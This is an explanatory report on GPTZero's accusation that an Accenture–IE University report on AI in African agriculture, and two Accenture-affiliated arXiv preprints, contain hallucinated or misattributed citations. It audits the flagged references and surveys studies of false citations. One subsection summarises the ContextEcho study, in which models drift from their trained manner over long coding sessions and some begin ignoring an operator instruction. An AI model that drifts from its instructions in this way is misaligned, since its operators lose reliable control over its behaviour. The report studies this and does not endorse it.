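# The accusation that Accenture published research with AI-hallucinated citations

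## What was Accenture accused of, and by whom?

In early November 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, said that a report on artificial intelligence in African agriculture contained 15 hallucinated citations, meaning references that an AI system had invented or garbled. The consulting firm Accenture had published the report a year earlier with IE University in Spain. Accenture promised to correct the report, but blamed the mistakes on human error and said it had found no evidence that AI had caused them.

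Accenture and GPTZero agree that the report contains errors but disagree about their source. GPTZero also flagged 16 citations in two research papers that Accenture employees posted online in 2026. Accenture's reply, as reported in the press, addresses only the agriculture report.

### The parties

Accenture is a Dublin-based firm that advises companies and governments, builds and runs computer systems for them, and takes over some of their routine office work. It is among the largest firms of its kind, with revenue of about $70 billion in the financial year to August 2025 and close to 780,000 employees. According to Sina's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Financial Times's reporting, Accenture has developed AI training courses for its employees and considers their use of AI when deciding promotions. A round of layoffs in 2025 mainly affected people the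 firm could not retrain in AI. In September 2026, Accenture became an independent assessor of the safety of AI models made by Anthropic, a leading AI developer.

Accenture had studied the unreliability of AI output well before the accusation. Fortune (2024) reported on a field experiment in which Accenture and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how well 140 Accenture research staff noticed errors in AI-generated text.

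The Africa Program at IE University, a private Spanish university best known for its business school, worked on the report with Accenture's African business. *Leapfrogging Development* (2025) examined how AI could help African economies earn more from cocoa, coffee and sugarcane. Beatrice Grace Aluoch Obado and Theodore Lechterman wrote for the university, and Satish Nrusimhadevara and Mayuri Naik for Accenture. Each institution also supplied a coordinator. Most headlines name only Accenture, but half of the authors worked for the university, and the reference list doesn't show which of the four introduced a particular error.

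Edward Tian and Alex Cui founded GPTZero in January 2023, and investors put $10 million into it in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). The company became known for its AI-text detector, software that estimates from the wording of a passage whether an AI system wrote it. Critics have long faulted such detectors for wrongly flagging text that a person wrote. GPTZero now also sells a citation checker, which searches the web and academic databases for each cited work and reports those it cannot match. Tian told Fortune that this is a different kind of problem, because it is possible to look up whether a cited paper exists. The accusation against Accenture rests on citations, so the complaints about AI-text detectors do not automatically apply to it.

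GPTZero gains from findings of this kind. In its account of an earlier case involving the consulting firm Deloitte, it told readers that its citation checker would have saved money. Going Concern reported in *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* that it got a news release about the accounting firm EY from a communications firm working for GPTZero. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation of the accounting firm PwC, says GPTZero found the reports in the series through an automated search.

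This interest is a reason to check GPTZero's findings but not to dismiss them, since anyone with access to a library catalogue can look up a citation. Because GPTZero used its automated search to look for the worst examples, the cases it published are weak evidence of how often consulting reports contain such errors.

The Financial Times, a London business newspaper, brought the accusation to a wide audience. Its journalists had previously verified GPTZero's research on PwC, according to International Accounting Bulletin. For the Accenture story, they examined examples from the agriculture report. According to Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026), the newspaper reported factual errors, problems with citations, and claims that it said the cited sources did not support. The journalists therefore confirmed that the report has faults, but examining examples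 is not the same as independently checking all 15 citations.

### What the accusation means

ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because a likely continuation can be false, their output can include hallucinations, which are false or invented content stated as fact. The University of Edinburgh warns its students that AI systems regularly fabricate references, "making them look realistic although the actual text does not exist".

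A wrong date in a bibliography is an error whoever put it there, but calling it a "hallucination" also claims that a language model produced it. GPTZero inspected the finished documents and could not see how anyone wrote them. "Flagged citation" is a more neutral name for a citation that GPTZero classed as hallucinated, because it leaves the cause open.

A faulty reference may be invented, meaning that the work does not exist, or altered, meaning that it points to a real work but gets the title, author, date, link or another detail wrong, or mixes the details of several works. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill report that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, but its title resembled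 that of a preprint (a research paper posted publicly before or without peer review) that he had put online in 2021.

An unsupported claim, by contrast, cites a source that exists, and the reference may be accurate, but the source does not say what the sentence says. For example, one passage in the agriculture report credits AI with better detection of a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador, but GPTZero says the cited study was about cocoa in Africa. Finding such a passage requires reading the source, because checking only that the cited work exists would not catch it.

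GPTZero calls the accidental creation of false references with a language model "vibe citing". In its investigation of the accounting firm KPMG, it applied the term to wholly fabricated references, to combinations of two or more real ones (such as one paper's authors with another's title), and to paraphrased or heavily altered versions of a real citation. It said that the definition excludes common human errors. Applying that exclusion requires judging which mistakes people commonly make, and Accenture's denial amounts to saying that GPTZero judged wrongly in this case. According to Sina's summary, a GPTZero co-founder said that the great majority of the errors fit the pattern of AI hallucination rather than the occasional slips of human research. Tech Times UK reports that GPTZero concedes its detection tools do not give definitive proof.

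Consulting firms give away reports that show off their expertise, which they call thought leadership. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes them more bluntly as reports designed to drum up consulting work. A release from Accenture (2026) is an example. The firm surveyed 1,891 employees in the United Kingdom with the polling company YouGov, and also ran a separate survey. It concluded that organisations acting together on five areas in which Accenture sells help (strategy, work, workforce, technology and security) are more than four times as likely to scale AI successfully as those that concentrate on one.

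The agriculture report is a less clear-cut example because it has academic co-authors and makes recommendations to governments, and Tech Times UK calls it a policy paper. Its launch also presented Accenture's name to a gathering of policy advisers.

### From publication to accusation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Publication date of the agriculture report on IE University's website. The two institutions launched it at Accenture's office in Johannesburg, as an official side event of the T20 summit. |
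| May and June 2026 | Accenture researchers posted two preprints, *ContextEcho* and *Authenticity Debt*, on arXiv, a public repository for research papers. |
| About 3 or 4 November 2026 | The Financial Times reported GPTZero's accusation and Accenture's denial. Sina carried its summary on 4 November. |
| 5 November 2026 | Tech Times UK gave GPTZero's counts for all three documents, along with IE University's response. |
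| 7 November 2026 | The technology site TechRadar covered the case. |
| Early December 2026 | No corrected version appears to have come out, and neither institution appears to have withdrawn the report. |

The T20, or Think20, brings together research institutes that advise the G20 group of large economies, whose presidency South Africa held in 2025. IE University's *New IE–Accenture Report Shows How AI Can Transform Africa's Place* presented the report as a contribution to the work of the T20's task force on digitalisation and as a source of "evidence-based policy recommendations" on AI. The report had circulated for almost a year when GPTZero's findings became public.

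According to Sina, Accenture first said there was no evidence that the errors resulted from AI hallucination, then added that it would correct the publication. Tech Times UK reports in more detail that Accenture told the Financial Times its review had found human error, said it would correct and republish the report, and declined to explain how it had reached its conclusion. IE University was more guarded about the cause, saying that its authors were reviewing the sources and data, and that it would correct any errors they confirmed and strengthen its safeguards.

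### Why some headlines have 15 and others 31

GPTZero flagged 15 of the 89 citations in the agriculture report, or about 17 per cent. It also flagged seven of 102 in *ContextEcho* and nine of 54 in *Authenticity Debt*, for a total of 31 of 245 across the three documents, or about 13 per cent.

A combined count for the three documents obscures who is responsible for each. Accenture co-published the agriculture report under its own name. GPTZero acknowledges that the two preprints were not official Accenture publications, although the researchers listed the company as their affiliation. Readers who see the combined count next to Accenture's denial may also think the company denied that AI was used in all three documents, but the coverage does not establish that Accenture investigated the preprints.

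The headline in Tech Times UK attributes all 31 to one "AI Report" and calls them fake. The article itself explains that GPTZero's examples include real publications with incorrect titles, dates or authors, and tells readers not to treat the total as a count of "proven nonexistent studies". TechRadar's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) used the smaller number, but its headline wrongly included case studies, referring to "as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies". GPTZero's 15 are all citations, and by Sina's account some of them have errors in the title or an author's name, which is not enough to make the cited work fictitious.

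Besides the false citations and misattributed research, Sina's summary lists case studies that do not seem to exist. Unsupported claims are a separate complaint, since a mismatch between a sentence and its source would not by itself get a citation flagged under GPTZero's definition. The number of nonexistent works may therefore be well below 15, while the agriculture report probably has more than 15 faults.

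## What is wrong with the agriculture report?

*Leapfrogging Development*, a 48-page report, argues that AI can help African countries keep more of the money their crops earn. It covers cocoa in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, coffee in Ethiopia and Kenya, and sugarcane in Mozambique and South Africa. Farmers there mostly sell raw crops, and foreign companies earn more by processing and branding them. Obado and colleagues see uses for AI in spotting plant disease, sorting coffee beans, planning deliveries and speeding up customs. They return most often to traceability, meaning records that show which plot of land a crop came from. European buyers need these records because of the EU Deforestation Regulation, a 2023 law intended to keep cocoa, coffee and some other goods grown on recently deforested land out of the EU market.

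Each section ends with recommendations to as many as six groups: global institutions, regional blocs, national governments, cooperatives and traders, donors and technology partners, and universities. Most of the advice is general, such as extending rural internet access, teaching digital skills and harmonising rules between countries. Some is specific, such as the advice that governments connect TRACE, a system for tracking Ethiopian coffee, to their customs systems and use AI-generated data as collateral so that women and young people can borrow more easily.

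*Leapfrogging Development* involved no fieldwork and has no data of its own. Its method section states that it draws "exclusively" on secondary sources, such as academic literature, policy documents and analyses of projects, and warns that many of these projects are early pilots. A factual statement in the report is therefore only as reliable as the work cited for it, whereas a bad reference in a report built on a survey or an experiment can leave the main findings unaffected. The preface even lists hallucination first among the "known limitations" of AI systems that generate text, and adds that many experts think such limitations cannot feasibly be overcome. The note to that sentence lists two books that attack exaggerated claims about AI, *AI Snake Oil* and *The AI Con*.

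### The flagged citations

The 15 citations that GPTZero flagged come from the 89 numbered notes at the back of the report. The notes cite about 90 works in all, because two notes list several works each and two others cite no publication. Of the two that cite nothing, one explains how AI that generates text differs from AI that makes predictions, and the other defines ChatGPT. The ChatGPT note looks like a reference, with ChatGPT in the author's place, but it does not indicate that anyone used the chatbot for the report.

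The press coverage does not give separate counts of invented and altered references among the 15. Sina mentions wrong titles and author names, so at least some of the 15 are probably altered references.

Several altered references are easy to confirm, whether or not GPTZero counted them. Note 75 credits a review of inequality in digital agriculture to "Hackford, S., Purnhagen, K., & Kuhlmann, M." *Sustainability* published the review in 2021, with the title, volume and article number that the note gives, but its only author is Sarah Hackfort, whose surname the note misspells.

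Wrong dates are more common:

- Note 15 dates a World Bank study of the African Continental Free Trade Area to 2018. The bank published it in 2020.
- Note 56 dates *Building Competitiveness in Africa's Agriculture*, also from the World Bank, to 2024. A World Bank book of that name came out in 2010.
- Note 43 dates a study of coffee and climate change to 2019. It appeared online in 2014 and in the journal *Climatic Change* in 2015, and the identifier printed in the note itself contains the earlier year.
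- Note 5 gives 2023 for a World Economic Forum article whose web address contains the date April 2024.

Note 19 cites a publication by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, about digital tools for easing trade, but links to the Pacific edition of UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report*. Either the title or the link is wrong. None of these errors would mislead a reader much, since the link or the title usually leads to the intended work, but they show that nobody checked the list closely before publication.

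It is harder to prove that a reference was invented, because a work that cannot be found may still exist. Search engines often miss small journals and charities' internal papers. Six notes most need checking because they do not link to the works they cite. Note 70 cites an article in the *East African Journal of Digital Development*, and note 81 an article on grading coffee by camera in the *Journal of Agricultural Informatics*, both with volume and page numbers. Note 48 credits a 2024 work on responsible AI in Africa to Adeniran and Pilling and to a publisher called the "AI Governance Initiative". Notes 61, 68 and 80 name specific publications by large organisations but link only to the organisations' home pages. The institutions that published the report could settle all six cases by producing copies of the works.

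Two further notes, 40 and 73, cite unpublished student projects at IE University. The projects may be sound, but outsiders cannot read them. One is the only source given for the claim that poor digital skills, weak rural connections and fragmented governance are holding back AI in East African coffee.

### The cocoa claim

The best-known example is in a box headed "Lessons from Latin America and Southeast Asia". There, the report credits predictive AI with significantly improving the detection of cocoa diseases, including swollen shoot, in Colombia and Ecuador. It puts the accuracy at up to 99.1 per cent and adds that detection times fell substantially. The citation to note 52 comes after the next sentence, which is about early warnings to farmers.

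Note 52 cites a 2024 article on detecting cocoa leaf diseases, by Kouassi, Diarra, Edi and Koua in the *Open Journal of Applied Sciences*. Nobody disputes that the article exists. According to Tech Times UK, GPTZero objects that the study concerned cocoa growing in Africa, not Latin America, so the article does not support the claim it is cited for.

A reader who knew cocoa would have wondered why Colombian and Ecuadorian farmers needed a detector for swollen shoot. It is a viral disease known chiefly from West Africa, where it has killed very large numbers of trees. The diseases that have done the most damage to cocoa in South America are fungal, especially frosty pod rot and witches' broom.

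The passage also claims more than a study of this kind can normally show. Judging by its title, the article describes a classifier, a program that sorts pictures of leaves into diseased and healthy or by type of disease. A neural network turns each picture into a set of numbers, and a second program, called XGBoost, uses those numbers to choose a category. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test pictures it sorts correctly, so a high score doesn't show that farmers in any country have used the program, that it works as well on a phone in a plantation, or that disease is now found sooner than before. Researchers would have to compare detection times with and without the tool to show that disease is found sooner.

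Correcting the place name would not fix the passage, because the report draws a lesson from the location. According to the box, such successes depend on strong cooperatives, public investment in research and tools adapted to local needs, and regions without these remain dependent on donors. The report uses the cocoa study as evidence that Latin America has what West Africa lacks. If the study was about African cocoa, it is evidence of AI research on the same crop and continent that the report presents as behind.

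Other statements in the same box have similar weaknesses. One refers to a "2025 systematic review" of AI in cocoa farming that supposedly found the technology can reduce crop losses. A systematic review gathers and assesses all the research on a question by a stated procedure. The sentence's two notes cite a web page by a firm called London Consultants Group International and a customer story from CropIn, which sells farming software. Neither looks like a systematic review. If either page describes one, the note should have cited the review itself.

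The box also describes Vietnam's cocoa sector as already using data platforms, run by cooperatives, to produce more consistent exports. One of the two sources is a general profile of Vietnamese agriculture from 2019. The other is a press release announcing a contest for digital tools to trace cocoa, which suggests the organiser was still looking for such tools.

### Sources about something else

Mismatches like the one in the cocoa passage appear throughout the report. Readers can spot many of them by comparing a sentence with the title of the source in its note. Titles are imperfect evidence, since a long document may mention almost anything, but some are so far from the subject of the sentence that the source is unlikely to support it.

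| Statement in the agriculture report | Work that the note lists |
|---|---|
| A World Bank pilot in Mozambique found that women adopt digital practices at higher rates after tailored training. | A World Bank study of the economic effects of the African free trade area (note 15) |
| Women in the sugarcane workforce of southern Mozambique own fewer smartphones and face language barriers with AI tools. | A Harvard master's thesis on mobile banking in Ghana (note 82) |
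| Cyclones strike Mozambique's sugar belt, and droughts are increasing in South Africa's interior. | A report on digital agriculture in Latin America (note 68) |
| AI models used in Africa come from abroad and learned from non-African data. | An article on data for higher-education policy, from a UNESCO institute for Latin America and the Caribbean (note 11) |
| Côte d'Ivoire exports about 72 per cent of its cocoa as whole beans, and Ghana 68 per cent. | Ghana's statistics on "non-traditional" exports, a category that leaves out cocoa beans (note 39) |
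| Kenyan systems follow lots of coffee from the mill to the Nairobi exchange. | An article on local-language AI services for Kenyan farmers (note 70) |
| Women do a disproportionate share of the field work in sugarcane. | A United Nations blog post about an AI summit in Kigali (note 76) |

One source is too old to support the claim it is cited for. The report describes pilot projects in Côte d'Ivoire that use blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard to alter, to prepare for the EU Deforestation Regulation. It cites the study of coffee and climate change (note 43), which came out about nine years before the EU adopted the law. The note incorrectly dates the study to 2019, but even that is too early. The report also cites the study for the loss of land suitable for cocoa, although the study is about coffee.

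The report, which Accenture co-published, also refers to Accenture research without telling readers where to find it. The section on trade states that AI could raise productivity in South African logistics by up to 30 per cent, and attributes this to "studies by Accenture" and by a South African journal of economics and management. The note lists no Accenture study. It lists one article from the journal, but the article's title refers to manufacturing, not logistics. The only Accenture work in the report's 89 notes is a description of a project for a client.

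The coffee section suggests that introducing AI-powered sorting machines across Ethiopia might increase coffee export earnings by $25 million to $40 million a year. It cites a story from the state-run Ethiopian News Agency whose headline attributes rising coffee exports to recent reforms. The story may contain the estimate, but the headline does not mention it, and the report does not explain how the range was calculated.

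Some note numbers may have shifted when separately written sections were combined, which would explain some of the mismatches. For example, a sentence about drones on South Africa's borders cites note 31, an article on border technology across Africa. An article specifically about South Africa's new border technology is note 32, which is cited for a more general claim about trade rules in the next paragraph. The introduction and the cocoa section also cite different sources for an identically worded statement that more than 80 per cent of Africa's agricultural exports leave the continent unprocessed. One cites an article from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the other cites a trade report from the African Export-Import Bank. Both sources may well contain the figure.

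Misplaced note numbers cannot explain all of the problems, because no other note in the list appears to cite a systematic review of AI in cocoa farming or a World Bank pilot with women farmers in Mozambique.

Many notes do fit their sentences. A description of electronic cargo tracking in East Africa cites a study of that system at Uganda's customs authority. The figure for cocoa lost to smuggling in Ghana, 160,000 tonnes in the 2023/24 season, comes from a Reuters article with that number in its headline. A finding about credit for sugarcane farmers in South Africa cites a study of that subject. The weak references are concentrated in the passages about how AI is already used on farms, which are also the passages meant to contribute something new.

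### The case studies

Sina's summary of the Financial Times article mentions case studies that do not seem to exist, but neither Sina nor Tech Times UK names them. The report does contain examples that a reader cannot trace. This is a less serious problem, and the text alone cannot show that the examples do not exist.

The most important of these examples is a mobile app in southern Mozambique. According to the sugarcane section, women-led cooperatives used the app in a 2024 pilot to record where and when they harvested their cane. Adoption was strong, supposedly because the project offered subsidised training, content in several languages and help from local people. The app also worked offline. The section does not name the app or any of the cooperatives, or give the number of users.

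The report calls the organisation behind the app the "Southern Africa AgriTech Network" in the main text and the "Southern African Agriculture Transformation Network" in note 71, and abbreviates both as SAATN. The note gives a title and a year but no link. An organisation with one of these names may have run such a pilot, and a small network's paper could be hard to find online. But a ministry or donor that wanted to copy the project would not know from the report which organisation to contact.

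The section contrasts this success with a failure in Limpopo, a province in the north of South Africa. A national programme there introduced satellite-based forecasts to help farmers use water more efficiently, but few cooperatives led by women or young people took them up. The report attributes this to weak connections, expensive data and poor digital skills. It gives no note for this example and does not name the programme. It is also unclear whether the example concerns sugarcane, since South Africa grows nearly all its cane in two other provinces, KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga.

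On the same page, the report refers to interviews in Limpopo in which young farmers said they were interested in AI tools but frustrated that nobody had consulted them about the design. The interviews again have no note, and the method section rules out fieldwork. They could come from another researcher's study, in which case the reference is missing. Otherwise, either the method section is wrong or the interviews have no known origin.

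Other case studies have traceable sources but are less independent than they look. A box on DP World, a Dubai-based port and logistics company, credits AI and related technology with savings of about 20 per cent over five years. Its note leads to a page on Accenture's website about its work for Imperial Logistics, an African logistics firm that DP World bought in 2022. The project is real, but the evidence for its success comes from the firm that sold the work, and the box does not mention Accenture's role.

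### Which recommendations depend on the weak evidence

Much of the report's advice would still stand if every doubtful citation were removed. *Leapfrogging Development* says that farmers without internet access cannot use online tools, which African governments already knew. The sources for that point, such as surveys of phone ownership by the mobile industry's trade body, are among the better ones. The calls for common standards across borders would also stand. The specific recommendations depend more on the doubtful citations.

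The report advises connecting TRACE to customs systems in both the summary for policymakers and the coffee section. It describes TRACE as a blockchain-backed platform, introduced by the Ethiopian government and partners, that stores the location of farms and the history of each harvest. The only source for that description is note 61, a 2024 publication credited to TechnoServe, an American non-profit organisation. TechnoServe has worked with Ethiopian coffee farmers for years, so such a publication is plausible, but the note links only to the organisation's home page. The report cites the same note in three other passages, on the price of AI sorting machines, cooperatives buying them jointly, and faster certification through digital records. If nobody can produce the publication, it would count as one bad citation under GPTZero's method, but four passages would lose all or part of their support.

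The report recommends that donors fund AI projects that work offline and in several languages, and that they extend tools designed for cooperatives led by women. This advice on inclusion depends mainly on the contrast between Mozambique and Limpopo. The ideas are sensible, but the evidence that such features lead farmers to adopt AI is a pilot by an organisation for which the report uses two different names, and a failed programme for which it cites no source. Two of the other statements about women in Mozambique cite note 15, on the free trade area, and note 82, on mobile banking in Ghana.

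The report also proposes using AI-generated data as collateral, but the passages that do so cite no sources. Lenders would want to know whether anyone has tried this and, if so, how many of the borrowers repaid.

The economic forecast behind all the recommendations is also poorly supported. The report states in both its trade section and its conclusion that AI could add $1.5 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2030. It puts the continent's present GDP at $3.4 trillion, so this would be a 44 per cent increase within about five years. The source is an article on the news website iAfrica with the same figure in its headline. The reference is probably accurate, and GPTZero would have had no reason to flag it, but a forecast that large needs a source that shows how it was calculated.

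Accenture has promised to correct and republish the report, and the value of the new version will depend on how Accenture handles passages like these. Correcting the year in note 43 would be easy, but the note would still cite a 2014 coffee study, which is not evidence of blockchain projects in Côte d'Ivoire. For each doubtful statement, Accenture would have to find a source that supports it, or delete the statement and reconsider any advice that depends on it.

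## What was found in the two arXiv papers, and how common is it in research?

The other 16 citations that GPTZero flagged come from two preprints about AI that Accenture researchers posted on arXiv in May and June 2026. A false reference does more damage in *Authenticity Debt*, which reviews other people's work, than in *ContextEcho*, which reports an experiment. The press coverage does not identify the flagged entries, but both reference lists are public, and each contains errors that a reader can confirm in a few minutes.

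### ContextEcho

AI companies train language models to respond in a certain manner. A programming assistant, for example, will usually say that it has no preferences when asked for its favourite programming language. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this manner lasts through hours of work. After a long coding session, some models answered "Python" instead. The paper calls this persona drift, which it defines as a change in how a model responds, without assuming that the model has a lasting self.

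To measure drift, the researchers took records of real coding sessions and copied the longest-studied one at 12 points. They asked the model a question at the end of each copy, then discarded the copy so that one question could not affect the next. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. Another language model scored every answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real session, so a positive gap means the session changed the model's manner.

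Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 points. Compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary, did not reliably undo the drift. A reminder of about 80 tokens (a few dozen words) restored the original manner in nearly all the models. In ordinary chat, drift also led some models to begin ignoring an instruction to give one command and nothing else.

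These results come from the team's own measurements, and a wrong name in the bibliography does not change them. The May version has 102 numbered references, which matches GPTZero's count. Several have the wrong authors:

- Entry 39 credits AgentBench, a test of AI agents, to Sayash Kapoor and four colleagues. Xiao Liu and a large team wrote it. Kapoor and the same four colleagues wrote the paper in entry 38.
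- Entry 51 credits "Jailbreaking black box large language models in twenty queries" to Xiaogeng Liu and three colleagues, who wrote a different paper on the same subject. Patrick Chao and colleagues wrote this one.
- Entry 65 names an "Evan MacDiarmid" among the authors of a paper on steering the model Llama 2. The real co-author is Evan Hubinger. Monte MacDiarmid is another researcher, who wrote a related paper with one of the same authors.
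- Entries 19 and 20 are the same paper with the same arXiv number, but the last author's surname is Jeon in one and Kim in the other.

All of these are altered references, since the cited works exist. The list also includes at least three other works twice, which can happen when co-authors merge their bibliographies without removing duplicates.

Ding and colleagues have since revised the paper. The new version dates from September 2026 or later, because it cites a preprint from that month. It uses 57 coding sessions instead of three. Its new reference list credits AgentBench to Xiao Liu's team, names Evan Hubinger correctly, and no longer includes the jailbreaking paper. Ding's team may have made these corrections before GPTZero's findings became public or in response to them.

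### Authenticity Debt

*Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* (2026) warns companies about "authenticity debt", a liability they may not notice. It builds up when an organisation uses AI-generated content without keeping verifiable records of where it came from, whether anyone altered it and who approved it. The organisation faces the consequences later, when a regulator, court or client asks for proof.

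The paper reviews the available defences, including watermarks (hidden signals that mark content as AI-made), detection software, and C2PA, a standard for attaching a cryptographically signed record of origin to a file. It concludes that none is enough alone and recommends combining them with human checks on high-stakes decisions. It advises against human review of every AI output, arguing that this would be unworkable and likely to create false confidence.

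A table of harms in the paper lists "hallucinated citations" as an example of misinformation, which it defines as unintentionally false or misleading content. GPTZero flagged nine of the paper's 54 citations, almost the same share as in the agriculture report.

*Authenticity Debt* has no experiment or survey of its own, so it also depends on its sources in the same way as the other document. Only one of the 54 entries in its reference list names an individual author, and several link only to an organisation's home page. Some entries appear to give a description instead of a title, such as "Audio Watermarking Survey". GPTZero's definition of hallucination includes wrong titles, so it may have counted some of these entries.

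Shorthand does not explain everything in the list as it stood in mid-June 2026:

- Entry 23, a well-known paper on generating images, has the date 2024. An arXiv number begins with the year and month of posting, and this one begins with December 2021. The text cites the paper for the removal of attribution from training data, which is not its subject.
- Entry 39 is called "AI Text Detection and Its Limitations" and also has the date 2024. Its arXiv number is from June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and belongs to a paper about a collection of deepfake videos. The text cites this entry for a labelling rule in the EU's AI Act, although the Act itself is entry 43.
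- Entry 22 gives the source as "Springer Machine Learning, 2024". The identifier in its link is that of a 2025 article in a different Springer journal, *AI & Society*.

The introduction contains a more serious mistake. It says that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, reported $2.95 billion in losses to "AI-driven fraud" in 2024. The commission's figure covers impostor scams of every kind, most of which need no AI. The sentence also cites a report by a different organisation, the Identity Theft Resource Center. A citation checker that confirmed only that the cited report exists would have passed the reference.

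### The total of 31

| Document | Flagged citations | All citations | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leapfrogging Development* | 15 | 89 | 16.9% |
| *ContextEcho* | 7 | 102 | 6.9% |
| *Authenticity Debt* | 9 | 54 | 16.7% |
| Total | 31 | 245 | 12.7% |

The combined rate of about 13 per cent does not describe any of the three documents well. *ContextEcho* has the longest reference list and the fewest flagged entries, which lowers the average.

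Accenture's connection to the preprints is limited. *ContextEcho* has six authors, three of whom work at the firm's Center for Advanced AI. The others are affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, or Argonne National Laboratory, or are independent. The May version carries an Accenture copyright line, which is a stronger link than an affiliation but does not show that the firm reviewed or published the paper. Accenture's reported explanation, human error, concerned only the agriculture report, so it covers at most 15 of the 31 flagged citations.

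### How many research papers are affected

Studies of false references report either the share of papers that contain at least one or the share of all references that are false. The first number is usually much larger, because a typical paper has dozens of references and only one has to be false for the paper to count. If a proportion *p* of references is false and they are spread randomly across papers, the share of papers with at least one false reference is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of references per paper. With 30 references and a false rate of 0.39 per cent, about 11 per cent of papers would be affected. The share is lower when false references cluster in a few papers.

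The broadest sample for the share of papers affected comes from the Nature investigation by Naddaf and Quill. They worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells a citation checker. Grounded AI randomly selected more than 4,000 publications from 2025 from five large publishers (Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley) and used its software to rank them by risk. Nature's reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine, and the reporters could not settle the remaining 13.

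That is about 1.6 per cent of the sample. If the same rate held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. This rough estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because nobody checked by hand a few hundred other publications in the sample that also looked risky, and because large publishers have more money for screening than small ones.

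Hallucinated citations have risen steeply in computer science, the field of both Accenture preprints. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one hallucinated citation, and half of those were from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. Naddaf and Quill put the total examined at almost 18,000 papers, and the affected share at about 0.3 per cent in 2024 and 2.6 per cent in 2025.

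GPTZero became known for detecting hallucinated citations through its work on papers from NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences. In January 2026, Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero had found more than 100 hallucinated citations in accepted papers. The web summary *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* gives 53 affected papers out of 4,841, or about 1.1 per cent. It wrongly attributes 100 or more false citations to each of the 53, when the 100 or so were the total, about two per affected paper. If NeurIPS papers average 40 references, which is only a plausible guess, that total is about 0.05 per cent of all citations in the 4,841 accepted papers.

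Some of the NeurIPS examples are hard to explain as innocent mistakes. One entry on GPTZero's list credits a real paper on web-browsing agents to "John Doe and Jane Smith" and gives an arXiv number ending in 00001. The names and number are placeholders that nobody would have copied from the paper itself.

GPTZero also found more than 50 hallucinated citations in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, and said that several peer reviewers had missed each one. According to Naddaf and Quill, GPTZero's wider screening for ICLR ran more than 700,000 citations through its software and set aside 9,000, about 1.3 per cent, for people to check. Around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. The organisers rejected the manuscripts with confirmed hallucinations but would not say how many.

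*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, used a stricter standard. It began with 464 suspicious references and classed only 30 as hallucinated after manual checks. These appeared in 14 papers, one of which had seven. At SIGCSE, the field's main conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 had the correct title and venue but entirely wrong authors, the same fault as *ContextEcho*'s entry for AgentBench. GPTZero and *Testing Our Foundations* therefore both count such entries as hallucinated, though both had to judge the cause from the finished text.

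Fabricated references seem less common in medicine, but the rate is rising there too. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The study found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

### How many citations are false

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of citations rather than papers. It covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, is a co-author.

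The team searched for each cited title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for any they had not found. Some real works always go unmatched because a database has missed them or software has misread the title. To account for this, the team measured the unmatched rate before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when it was stable, and attributed the later increase to language models. This method can estimate how many false references a large collection contains, but it cannot identify them individually.

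By August 2025 the increase was 0.39 per cent of citations on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 if the trend held through December. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, well after researchers started writing with chatbots. The team suggests that newer AI tools, which search the web and assemble citations automatically, may explain the delay.

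The biomedical figures from the two large studies look similar but measure different things. One in 458 papers is 0.22 per cent of papers, whereas the PubMed Central figure is 0.27 per cent of citations. Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so 0.27 per cent means roughly 14 false citations per 100 papers. The Lancet study found about two affected papers per 1,000 in the same year. Even if false citations are heavily clustered in a few papers, the two results are far apart. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess, which would also include false references that nobody has confirmed individually.

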